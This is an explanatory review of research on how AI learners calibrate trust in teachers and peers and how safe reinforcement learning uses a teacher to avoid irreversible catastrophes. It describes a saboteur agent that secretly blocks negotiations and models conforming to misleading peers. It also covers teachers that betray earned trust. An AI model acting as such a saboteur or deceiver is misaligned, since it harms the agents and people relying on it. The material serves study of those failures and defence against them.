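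A teacher's skill can vary sharply from one subject to the next. In *BaRe-Mem*, Feng, Huang and Poria (2026) measured six small models that later served as teachers. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B correctly answered 84% of questions about everyday physical situations but only 13% of difficult reasoning puzzles. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 56% and 46%, respectively. A learner that chose between these two using one trust value per teacher would follow the weaker one on one of the subjects.

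### Giving up a right answer

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured how often models change their answers when others disagree. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. In the baseline, where three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9%. The effect was smaller when all six gave the right answer, which raised the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

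The baseline exaggerates this difference because the right answer already had the most support among the divided peers, so making them unanimously right changed less than making them unanimously wrong. Qu and colleagues add that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons. The models also varied widely. When the peers were unanimously wrong, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers and Gemma-2-9B only 18.4%.

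Changing an answer under such pressure can be sensible. Suppose a learner is 80% sure of its answer, there is only one alternative, and six independent teachers, each right 60% of the time, all choose that alternative. Combining these probabilities makes the alternative 74% likely. But the models had no information about their peers' reliability or independence, and they responded to cues that carried little information. When the peers were divided, giving one of them a title such as "team leader" raised the share of abandoned right answers from 15.6% to 20.6%.

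An arbitrary group label can change how often a model follows its peers. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models the answers of seven peers who all made the same mistake. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The rate was 16.4% when the prompt assigned the model and its peers to "Group Blue", and 4.2% when it assigned the peers to "Group Green" instead. In human experiments, a single ally who gives the right answer greatly reduces conformity, but here, averaged over several kinds of group, an ally from the majority's own group made no difference. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the ally did not, the model followed the majority more often, 21.4% of the time.

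Asking the models to reason before answering cut the basic rate from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the group effects. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, however, step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful changes only when the peers were unanimously wrong. Asking the models to reflect on their answers made them less likely to change any answer, right or wrong.

Telling a model how reliable a source is may not help either. On a question with four options, suppose a source is right with probability r and otherwise names one of the wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, its hint should multiply the odds of the named option by 3r/(1 − r). A hint from a source that is right 70% of the time should raise an option from 20% to 64%. A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its hint should change nothing. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues,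 2026) found that two small reasoning models became substantially more likely to choose the named option even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25% or zero. The models could follow a plain statement that an option was wrong, so their difficulty was in inferring this from the stated accuracy. One model, given a hint from the user's pet, wrote in its reasoning, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." Larger models may do better, but these results are a reason to calculate trust outside the text the model reads.

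### A memory of who was right about what

BaRe-Mem does this with a regression. When a language model reads a question and a proposed answer, it represents them internally as long lists of numbers, and similar questions produce similar numbers. BaRe-Mem uses these numbers to predict whether the answer is right:

score = w_k · q + w_c · c + w_0

Here q is the question and c is the proposed answer. The weights w_k are specific to teacher k, so the first term estimates how good that teacher is at questions of this kind. The second term depends on the answer, whoever gave it, and w_0 is a constant. BaRe-Mem treats the learner as one more source of answers, which lets it estimate how well the learner would do alone.

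The weights start at zero, with a normal distribution expressing the uncertainty about them. Once the correct answer is known, the target s is +1 if the proposed answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. BaRe-Mem then updates the mean weights m by Bayes' rule:

m ← m + g (s − x · m), where g = Sx / (1 + x · Sx)

Here x contains all the inputs and S is the covariance matrix of the weights, which measures the remaining uncertainty. The gain g is large when the memory has little evidence about such questions, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. Trust is the probability that the answer is right:

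trust = Φ( μ / √(1 + v) )

where μ is the predicted score, v is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The numbers assume a single input fixed at 1 and a starting variance of 1, which makes them easy to follow. The last column gives the trust the beta model would assign.

| Verified answers | Gain | Predicted score | Variance | Trust | Beta model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
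| 1 right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 2 right | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| 2 right, then 1 wrong | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

In this simple case, the two methods nearly agree. With the full set of inputs, each verified answer also changes trust on similar questions but has little effect on unrelated ones. The learner therefore doesn't have to divide a teacher's record into subjects by hand and start each subject with an empty record.

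The regression has two weaknesses. First, Feng and colleagues prove that the order of the evidence does not affect the result. On similar questions, a teacher that was right 100 times and then wrong 100 times would get the same trust as one that was wrong 100 times and then right 100 times. Second, trust tends to stay too high for very bad teachers. In the one-input case it never falls below Φ(−1), or about 0.16, and in the experiments teachers that were almost always wrong kept a trust of about 0.2.

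BaRe-Mem uses trust to adjust the learner's *attention*, the mechanism that determines how strongly each earlier piece of text influences what the model writes next. Before the model normalises its attention weights, BaRe-Mem multiplies those on teacher k's words by

(trust in k / highest trust in any teacher)^γ

If two teachers have trust values of 0.8 and 0.4 and γ is 1, the second teacher's words get half their usual weight. This requires no retraining. But only the ratio between the trust values matters, so two teachers with a trust of 0.2 each keep their full influence, as they would with 0.9 each.

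### When to consult at all

The learner therefore needs a separate rule for ignoring all its teachers. BaRe-Mem estimates the learner's accuracy if it consults them as

A(T) = Tρ + (1 − T)(κ − δ)

T is the highest trust in any teacher, κ is the learner's accuracy alone, ρ is its accuracy when it has good advice, and δ is the accuracy it loses through bad advice. The memory supplies T and κ for each question, and a second small regression estimates ρ and δ from past results. The learner consults if A(T) is at least κ. When good advice helps and bad advice hurts, this means that T must reach

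T* = δ / (ρ + δ − κ)

With illustrative values of κ = 0.665, ρ = 0.85 and δ = 0.20, the trust threshold is 0.20/0.385, or 0.52. At a trust of 0.4, consulting would give an expected accuracy of 0.62, so the learner should answer alone. At 0.7, it would give 0.73, so the learner should consult. If the learner's own accuracy were 0.80, the threshold would rise to 0.80. A learner that is more accurate alone than with good advice should never consult.

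This explains quantitatively why a beginner may sensibly follow a teacher that an expert should ignore. The estimates need not be exact, because the learner only has to know which option is better. A wrong choice does much harm only when the two options differ a lot.

### As the advice gets worse

Feng and colleagues tested the method on about 17,400 questions from six benchmarks, covering subjects from everyday physics to language understanding. Six teachers answered each question. The researchers then replaced a growing share of the teachers' answers with wrong ones that were fluent and relevant. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with Qwen3-14B as the learner.

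| Method | 0% misleading | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Reads all the advice | 69.8 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 55.2 | 50.6 |
| Two rounds of debate | 69.2 | 66.7 | 62.6 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| Majority vote of the teachers | 64.1 | 48.7 | 24.5 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| Weights advice by trust, always consults | 75.6 | 72.1 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 54.7 |
| BaRe-Mem | 76.1 | 72.8 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
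| *Questions on which BaRe-Mem consults* | *90%* | *83%* | *76%* | *61%* | *21%* |

With honest teachers, nearly all of the improvement came from weighting them by trust, and the option to decline added only half a point. Weighting was no longer enough as the advice got worse, and the learner that always consulted its teachers fell below its solo score once three quarters of the answers were misleading. When all of the answers were misleading, the option to decline added 13.9 points, since identifying the least bad teacher doesn't help much if they are all wrong.

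Even then, BaRe-Mem scored 2.1 points more than the learner alone. Since it consulted on only 21% of the questions, it must have gained about 10 points on those. The rule is more likely to consult when its estimate of the learner's own accuracy is low, so the learner alone would probably have done poorly on these questions. With fully misleading advice, all six models that served as learners scored 1.5 to 2.8 points above their solo scores.

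Declining advice mattered much less on mathematics, coding and reading questions. Qwen3-14B scored 72.9% alone and 73.2% when it read all the advice, even though that advice was fully misleading. The harm from a given share of bad advice can thus vary by subject, which is a reason to learn δ from experience.

These misleading answers simulate a bad teacher better than a cunning one. The researchers fixed the share of misleading answers in advance, so no teacher built up trust in order to betray it. The regression has no forgetting factor, so it would be slow to detect a teacher that did.

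In another test, a lead model assigned 6,404 subtasks to worker models and could try another worker after a failure. With BaRe-Mem choosing the workers, the models completed 52% to 55% of the tasks, depending on the lead model. This was 9.1 to 11.4 percentage points more than when the lead model chose by itself, but only 1.8 to 4.9 points more than with a rule that chose the workers with the most past successes.

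### Judging the teacher before reading the answer

A language model can also read a teacher's record and judge it in words, but *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to neglect the record when they can see the current answers. The study used reinforcement learning to train two 3-billion-parameter models. Each model saw a new question, two teachers' answers to it, and five past rounds in which one teacher had always been right and the other always wrong. In the final test, the teachers' roles were swapped, so the one with the perfect record was wrong and the other was right. A model that relied on the record should have failed badly, but on mathematics problems where the teachers showed their reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, because it had been judging the arguments. That worked as long as one argument was sound,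 but when both teachers were wrong, accuracy fell to 48.7%.

Their remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, separates the two judgements:

1. The model sees only the past rounds. It writes a profile of the teachers and names the most reliable one.
2. The model sees this profile, the new question and the teachers' answers, but no longer the past rounds. It then gives its own answer.

Training rewards the model for naming the right teacher in step 1 and for answering correctly in step 2. This raised Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 86.5% to 100% on both mathematics and coding problems. When the teachers gave only their answers, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 81.1% in mathematics and from 75.7% to 89.2% in coding. The gains depended on keeping the two steps separate. When the model was rewarded for naming the right teacher but saw everything at once, its accuracy on the answers-only mathematics problems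 fell from 73.0% to 62.2%, because it learned to guess the reliable teacher from the current answers.

A harder test used four teachers and graduate-level science questions. One teacher was always right, and the other three gave answers based on reasoning with small deliberate errors. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly when it saw the teachers' current answers without their reasoning.

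| Model | Alone | With teachers, no record | With Epistemic Context Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 55.0 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 52.5 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.5 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |

The test had only 40 questions, so each was worth 2.5 percentage points. All five models did better with the record than without it. But a model that knew no science could have scored 100% by finding the teacher that was always right and copying it. The two small models fell far short of that, even after being trained for the task.

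Stronger trust also makes the model more vulnerable to a trusted teacher that turns dishonest. When the researchers swapped the teachers' roles for models using Epistemic Context Learning, accuracy dropped sharply, by more than 40% for Gemini 3 Flash, which confirms that the models used the record. Zhou and colleagues warn that reliable peers may later fail or fall under someone else's control. BaRe-Mem offers some protection because its term for the content of an answer can lower the trust in a single suspicious answer from a good teacher.

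### From a good estimate to a good decision

Even when a learner consults better teachers, its answers may not improve. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave each of six agents one passage, and only two of the passages contained evidence for the answer. The agents could read one another's answers and revise their own. A bandit method learned over 40 questions which peers were useful, and the researchers then either kept or erased its memory for the next 40. Keeping the memory increased the share of consultations with another agent that held evidence by about 4 to 5 percentage points. Final answers did not measurably improve: on a scale from 0 to 100, the score changed by −1.3 points for one model and +0.2 for the other, and both margins of error included zero. The memory redirected only about one consultation in twenty,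 so it was unlikely to produce a large gain.

After estimating how much to trust a partner, an agent must still decide how to act on that estimate. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate, check, help or take over. The prompt states every probability and cost, so they could calculate the best decision at each stage.

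In one scenario, a partner performs a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another X. For each type, the partner has a 70% chance of being competent. A competent partner succeeds 90% of the time and an incompetent one 30%. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's competence at X to an even chance. Suppose the first job succeeds:

1. The chance that the partner is competent at X rises from 0.70 to 0.875.
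2. Allowing for the software change, it falls to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725.
3. The partner will then succeed at the last job with probability 0.735.
4. A failure there costs 12, so delegating has an expected cost of 3.18. A guaranteed backup costs 3.50, so the model should delegate.

If the first job had failed, delegating the last one would have an expected cost of 5.88, and the model should buy the backup. The result of the Y job is irrelevant to this choice.

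The best of seven models, GPT-5.6 Sol, made all three decisions correctly in 96.9% of the scenarios. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 62.3% and Qwen3.8 27B in 56.5%. Most models reacted to evidence in the right direction but often chose the wrong remedy. For example, after a partner succeeded, Sonnet bought a performance contract when the cheaper default was enough, and after a partner failed, it bought an even more expensive guarantee.

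The models also paid for information they did not need. Sonnet tested the partner in 29 of the 32 scenarios where testing was not worth the fee, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 26. Across all seven models, 61 of 108 such tests had no value even before counting the fee. Yet some models overlooked information they could get through ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first step was a slightly more expensive way of working that revealed how good the partner was. Sol chose it every time, Sonnet once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never. On seven of these tasks, the researchers also offered the information as an explicit audit, and Sonnet then bought it every time.

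Chu and Huang also told the models the exact probability of each possible state of the partner, which separates estimating trust from acting on it. In 24 scenarios, this corrected some decisions and worsened others. Haiku, for example, improved on six decisions and did worse on five, so accurate trust was not enough for it to choose well. Because the prompts stated all the rules and probabilities, even Sol's near-perfect score does not show that it could estimate the probabilities from the fluent advice of an unfamiliar teacher.

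### The trust-agreement gap

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* examines how agents act on trust when they negotiate. Five agents negotiate a package of five issues with four options each. A proposal passes if four of the five accept it, including the proposer. One agent secretly wants every negotiation to fail. The same agents play 20 games of up to 15 rounds each and carry only their trust scores from one game to the next. Every game has at least one deal that would satisfy all four honest agents.

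The agents estimated trustworthiness well. The main setting had two hard bargainers, who hold out for more than their minimum. By the fifth game in that setting, honest agents trusted the saboteur least in at least 82.5% of assessments, whether they used the beta model, a fixed set of criteria, or their own criteria. The beta model was the most dependable of the three across the two language models studied most closely.

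But giving agents these scores alone did not significantly raise the rate of agreement in any condition. The researchers then reused the same scores and told agents how to use them when proposing and voting. The table shows the results for Grok-4.1-Fast with one hard bargainer. In that setting, agents without trust scores reached agreement in 45.5% of games.

| How agents form trust | Agreement with scores only | Agreement with the same scores and instructions |
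|---|---|---|
| Beta model | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Fixed criteria | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| The model's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

The researchers define the *trust-agreement gap* as the agreement lost when agents use trust less well than they could. The gap is at least 30.5 percentage points for the beta model here. The instructions alone cannot explain the gap, since agents with the same instructions but uninformative scores did not significantly outperform agents without scores. The gap was much smaller and statistically uncertain with two hard bargainers. Gemini-2.5-Flash also gained less from trust than Grok, although its estimates were more accurate when it chose its own criteria.

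The voting rule explains many of the failures. A deal can pass despite one rejection, so if the saboteur always rejects, any honest agent can block the deal by rejecting it too. In about 90% of Gemini's failed games in the main setting, the saboteur and one hard bargainer rejected a proposal that was acceptable to all the honest agents. The hard bargainer usually knew whom to distrust, but it rarely noted (in 0.8% of cases) that its own vote was decisive. Some agents mistakenly reasoned that the saboteur's rejection had already blocked the deal. The instructions helped Grok mainly by changing how it voted.

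### Who marks the answers?

BaRe-Mem, the peer memory and Epistemic Context Learning all rely on someone who knows the correct answers. BaRe-Mem updates its regression with verified results, and the peer memory learns from a score against a reference answer. Zhou and colleagues define the past rounds in Epistemic Context Learning as containing only questions and answers, so the model must judge for itself who was right. But during training, the small models were rewarded for naming a teacher that the researchers knew to be reliable. The negotiating agents did not need the correct answers because the saboteur's public votes and proposals showed its obstruction, but a teacher that gives plausible wrong answers does not provide such visible evidence.

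Verification needn't be frequent, since BaRe-Mem clearly benefited from feedback on fewer than 1% of the questions, or about 170. Once a correct answer is known, the memory can also record whether each teacher that answered was right, including those the learner ignored, which avoids selective feedback. This advantage disappears if teachers answer only when the learner consults them.

A model's own judgement can be a poor substitute for an answer key. In the test with worker models, Ministral-8B, as the lead model, completed 41.6% of tasks when it accepted every first report and 40.8% when it checked the reports itself and could try another worker. It completed 55.0% when the reports were checked against the benchmark's answer key. In all three cases, the memory still learned from the correct answers. Outside a benchmark, the correct answer may become known only after someone has acted on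 the advice.

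## Can a learner rely on a teacher when some mistakes cannot be undone?

A learner in Mountain Car can discover that a teacher is bad by following its advice and wasting a few steps. If the track ran along a cliff, following one bad recommendation could end the learning for good. *Safe reinforcement learning* deals with such tasks. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the field's goal as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints, both during training and in deployment. A robot that crashes ten times during training therefore fails to meet this goal, even if it drives perfectly afterwards.

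Researchers often express safety constraints by giving each action a cost as well as a reward and requiring the learner to keep its total expected cost below a limit. But the learner has to respect the limit from its first step, before it knows what is costly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that guarantees of this kind assume the learner either knows in advance which actions are dangerous, or knows one safe policy and can start afresh at regular intervals. Without such help, trial and error cannot guarantee both safety and reward.

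### Heaven or Hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". A learner has two untried actions. One leads to Heaven, a state with a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to Hell, where the reward is always 0. The learner cannot leave either state once it enters, and it has no information about which action leads to which.

Suppose a learner picks the left action with probability p. It ends up in Hell with probability p if left leads there, and 1 − p if right does. At least one of these numbers is 0.5 or more, so for every learner there is a version of the problem in which it goes to Hell at least half the time. In that version it loses about 500 points on average over 1,000 steps, and about 1,000 over 2,000 steps. Adding a safe third action worth 0.5 points per step does not remove the dilemma, because a learner that always takes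 it avoids Hell but gives up half a point at every step forever.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state like Hell a *trap*, where regret grows in proportion to time whatever the learner does. Kosoy notes that algorithms with a random exploration phase eventually enter every trap they encounter. Suppose one of three actions beside the cliff is fatal. A learner that explores at random 5% of the time picks that action on about one visit in 60, so it has an 81% chance of falling within 100 visits.

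Most proofs about reinforcement learning avoid the problem of traps, which are states from which the learner cannot recover. Some assume that the learner can get from any state to any other, or that it starts again after each episode. Others measure regret only from the learner's present position. By that measure, a learner stuck in a trap is performing perfectly if no action there could earn more.

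Trying to meet even this lenient measure can lead a learner into disaster. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that are certain to become optimal, from wherever they happen to be, in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never rule out a behaviour after a finite number of trials, because in some possible environment one more trial would bring the maximum reward for ever. If each trial has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, 500 trials destroy it with a probability of 99.3%. The paper proves that the agent will either be destroyed or become unable to cause its own destruction, which for a capable agent would mean a severe loss of abilities. The proof assumes that the real environment does not offer near-maximum reward for ever. A more cautious agent may decide that further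 exploration is not worth the risk, but it then has no guarantee of finding the best policy.

A teacher can break the deadlock because it may already know where the actions lead. In Heaven or Hell, one correct answer is enough.

### A teacher that never enters a trap

In Kosoy's method, the learner can either act or delegate at each step. When it delegates, the teacher acts in its place, and the learner sees both the action and the result. This is equivalent to asking for advice and always following it. Kosoy calls a teacher *sane* if it meets two conditions in every state:

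- It never takes an action that destroys long-term value, so it never enters a trap.
- It takes a best action with a probability above some fixed minimum, ε.

A sane teacher can still be very weak. Where no action is dangerous, even a teacher that acts at random is sane if ε is small enough. A learner that always delegated to it would do badly, so the learner must also find out for itself which actions earn the most reward.

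The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each describes both how the environment works and how the teacher behaves. The learner then proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and plans to follow that hypothesis's best policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the teacher might take the same action here under every remaining hypothesis. If so, it acts. If not, it delegates.
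3. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the result and any action by the teacher.
4. It drops every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

The check works because a sane teacher never enters a trap, so any action it might take must be safe. In Heaven or Hell, suppose that under hypothesis A, left leads to Heaven and the teacher goes left, while under hypothesis B, right leads to Heaven and the teacher goes right. The learner draws A and wants to go left. Under B the teacher would never go left, so the learner delegates. The teacher goes left, so one delegation is enough to rule out B.

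A learner that drops unlikely hypotheses does not have to delegate every time a far-fetched one forbids an action. However, there is a small risk that it will drop the true hypothesis. Kosoy bounds this risk by η(N − 1), where N is the number of hypotheses and η is the probability threshold for dropping one. With 100 hypotheses and a threshold of 0.0001, the bound is about 1%.

Kosoy's bounds depend on the discount factor γ through the horizon h = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps the learner takes into account. Regret grows at most in proportion to h^(3/4), and the number of delegations at most in proportion to h^(1/4). Ignoring constants, the bounds for a horizon of 10,000 steps are 1,000 for regret and 10 for delegations. For a horizon of a million steps, they are about 32,000 and 32, so the bound on regret per step falls from 0.1 to about 0.03.

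However, the constants can be large. The regret bound contains a factor of N^1.5, which is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. The proof also requires a finite number of states.

### Letting the teacher explore

Cohen and colleagues remove the condition that the teacher must sometimes act optimally, and they allow infinitely many states. Their learner, Mentee, keeps beliefs about the environment and the teacher's policy. When it acts for itself, it takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. It explores by handing control to the teacher, and is more likely to do so the more it expects to learn about the environment and the teacher. Since there is only a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over control falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's expected future reward eventually at least matches the teacher's.

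Mentee is an ideal that no computer can run exactly, so the experiment used an approximation in a 10-by-10 grid. Each square had a 20% chance of being a trap that, once entered, deducted 30 points per step forever. The teacher knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher on average than its teacher and three agents designed to become optimal by exploring on their own. Those three kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the teacher on about 7% of steps.

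But the theorem applies only to Mentee's exploration. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no guarantee of the agent's safety on the whole", because a learner that generalises badly may enter a trap while pursuing reward.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses this gap by making the learner pessimistic about anything new. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner believes a very bad reward, −L, is also possible. Experience gradually convinces it that familiar behaviour will not lead to −L, but it cannot rule this out for a new scheme. Suppose it earns 0.9 per step and finds a scheme that might earn 1. It will accept a risk of failure of up to 10% if the worst reward it considers possible is 0, but only about 0.1% if that reward is −100.

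A teacher takes over whenever the learner's predicted value falls to −1 or below. The learner also hands control to a randomly chosen teacher at random moments, which become rarer over time. Ebtekar and Cohen prove two results:

- The number of steps at which the learner does noticeably worse than its best teacher grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000.
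- When acting for itself, the learner is never the first to cause an event that a sufficiently short program could recognise. If no teacher ever causes an explosion, for example, neither does the learner, provided that "explosion" has a simple enough definition.

With the settings in the proof, the learner becomes independent slowly. With γ = 0.99, random handovers alone would still leave a teacher in control about 70% of the time after a million steps, and about a quarter of the time after a billion.

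These teachers must know a safe action but need not recognise every dangerous one. This is an advantage over methods in which a person watches the learner and vetoes its mistakes. Cohen and colleagues argue that a person may avoid a complex, dangerous series of actions only because it is unfamiliar, and might not see the danger if a learner tried it.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

Bayesian learners need a list of hypotheses that includes the truth, and updating it can take too much computation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the list with a measure of similarity. At each step, their learner sees an input, such as an X-ray, and either acts or asks the teacher what it would do. Let μ_t be the probability that the action at step t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The learner tries to maximise its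 overall chance of survival, which is the product

μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T

A learner's chance of surviving a run is the product of its chances of surviving each step, so small risks compound. A learner that is 99.9% safe at every step has an excellent average but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. For a 99% chance, it has to be about 99.999% safe at each step. Regret here is the teacher's chance of surviving all T steps minus the learner's. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require this total regret to approach zero as T grows, whereas ordinary online learning only requires the average regret per step to do so.

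The learner never observes these probabilities. It can see whether a catastrophe has happened, but not how close it came. The teacher's answers are its only feedback, so it needs a way to apply them to new inputs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call their assumption *local generalization*:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

Here m(x) is the teacher's action for input x, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs. If the learner copies the teacher's action for a similar input, the extra risk is at most L times the distance. Suppose the input is the size of a spot on an X-ray and L is 0.1 per millimetre. Treating a 3.1 mm spot as the teacher treated a 3 mm spot then adds at most one percentage point of risk. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails when distance is measured by size alone. It could still hold if the inputs were described in a way that places these two spots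 far apart.

Local generalization alone is not enough to prevent a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks the teacher on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause one, even if the teacher is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the learner cannot use an answer from one section to infer the correct action in another.

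For example, take a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with inputs between 0 and 1 and L = 1. At least 90% of the sections never receive a question, so the learner has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds at most 0.005% to the risk, but the learner makes so many that its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

The teacher in this example follows a policy too irregular to learn. The positive result therefore assumes that the teacher's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for ordinary online learning, such as "operate if the spot is larger than some size". The algorithm has two parts:

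1. The learner gives each candidate policy a weight and chooses among them at random according to these weights. On randomly chosen steps it asks the teacher, then lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer.
2. Before taking the chosen action, it looks for the most similar input for which the teacher recommended that same action. If even that input is too far away, it asks the teacher and does what the teacher would do.

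The weights limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the check for unfamiliar inputs limits how much risk each mistake adds. Together they make the regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks a question approach zero.

### From survival to reward

A car can avoid catastrophe by staying parked, but then it never reaches its destination. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues therefore extend the method to tasks in which the learner must also earn reward and its actions have lasting effects. Their proof has three steps, called *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

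Take 10,000 steps, and start with an algorithm that makes at most 5 mistakes when someone tells it the right action after every step.

1. *Fewer answers.* The learner asks on a random 10% of steps and learns only from those. The bound on its expected mistakes rises tenfold, to 50.
2. *Avoiding catastrophe.* The learner also asks in unfamiliar states. If the threshold for "unfamiliar" limits the extra risk of each mistake to 0.1%, then 50 mistakes add at most 5%.
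3. *Earning reward.* The learner's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most that 5% multiplied by the number of steps, or about 500 points out of a possible 10,000.

The last reduction needs no change to the algorithm. Since the learner never sees the probabilities of catastrophe, its guarantee holds for any definition of "catastrophe" that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore treat drifting away from the states the teacher would have reached as a catastrophe. If the learner seldom drifts, it visits nearly the same states as the teacher and acts in nearly the same way there, so it earns nearly the same reward. This requires local generalization to hold for the effects of actions too, meaning that the teacher's action must lead to similar results in similar states.

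Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for tasks with both traps and infinitely many states. That matters outside simulations, where a learner may never see exactly the same state twice. But the bounds on both regret and questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe a state. Ignoring constants, the limit for a million steps is about 32,000 questions for n = 1, 530,000 for n = 10, and 930,000 for n = 100. A real learner might ask fewer questions than these upper limits, but for complex inputs the bounds guarantee almost no independence from the teacher.

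The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how far a state is from those it has asked about. Reliably recognising unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem, and the researchers say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

### Nearly as good as what?

A guarantee of low regret depends on what it compares the learner with.

| Work | What the guarantee requires of the teacher | What it compares the learner with |
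|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Sanity in every state | The best possible policy from the start |
| Cohen and colleagues | A policy among those the learner considers possible | The teacher, if it took over from the learner's present position |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Nothing about its quality | The best of several teachers, if it took over from the learner's present position |
| Plaut, Zhu and Russell | A fixed, learnable policy with local generalization | The teacher's chance of avoiding catastrophe on the same inputs |
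| Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues | A fixed, learnable policy with local generalization | The teacher's total reward from the same starting state |

Suppose a learner goes to Hell when its teacher would have gone to Heaven. Under the definition of Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, the learner loses a point at every step from then on, so its regret is as bad as it can be. Mentee's guarantee would still hold, because a teacher that took over in Hell could do no better. Ebtekar and Cohen's reward guarantee would also hold, so they need their separate result about events that the learner is never the first to cause.

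Only Kosoy guarantees that the learner will approach the best possible policy, and this guarantee also requires the most of the teacher. Mentee can surpass its teacher, as it did in the grid, but is not guaranteed to. The learner of Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues learns only from the teacher's answers, not from rewards, so it cannot discover a better policy than the teacher's.

Except in Kosoy's case, the reward and survival guarantees do not establish whether the teacher is safe. If the teacher avoids catastrophe with 99.9% probability and the learner's regret is 1%, the learner survives with 98.9% probability. If the teacher's probability is 60%, the learner's is 59%, even though its regret is still 1%. If the teacher is certain to cause a catastrophe, the guarantee is trivial because no learner can do worse.

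Even with a very good teacher, the risk of an irreversible mistake becomes large over a long enough period. A teacher that is 99.99% safe at each step, or a learner that imitates it perfectly, has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 100,000.

### Does such a teacher exist?

Surgeons lose patients and good drivers crash, so a teacher that avoids every catastrophe may not exist. Kosoy's conditions also require the teacher to be safe in every state, including states it would never have reached by itself. Suppose an AI system is halfway through building a nuclear reactor when it hands over to a person who knows nothing about reactors. That person may do something disastrous, even if they are perfectly safe in their own work.

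Kosoy has replied to this objection in several ways. The 2019 paper argues that assuming prior knowledge is reasonable because people already have the knowledge needed for any task a person can accomplish, so the challenge is to transfer it to the learner. This argument is convincing for routine driving, where a competent person rarely causes a disaster, but less so for tasks that nobody has done before.

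Kosoy suggests addressing the problem of the half-built reactor by having the teacher keep a diary of its reasoning, which the learner would also have to maintain when it acts. A sensible teacher would not start building a reactor without a written explanation of how reactors work, so a learner that takes only actions the teacher might take would not either. When the learner handed over control, the teacher could read the diary and continue building. The proposal assumes that writing in the diary has no side effects and that the teacher understands what it reads. A fluent but mistaken explanation could mislead the teacher.

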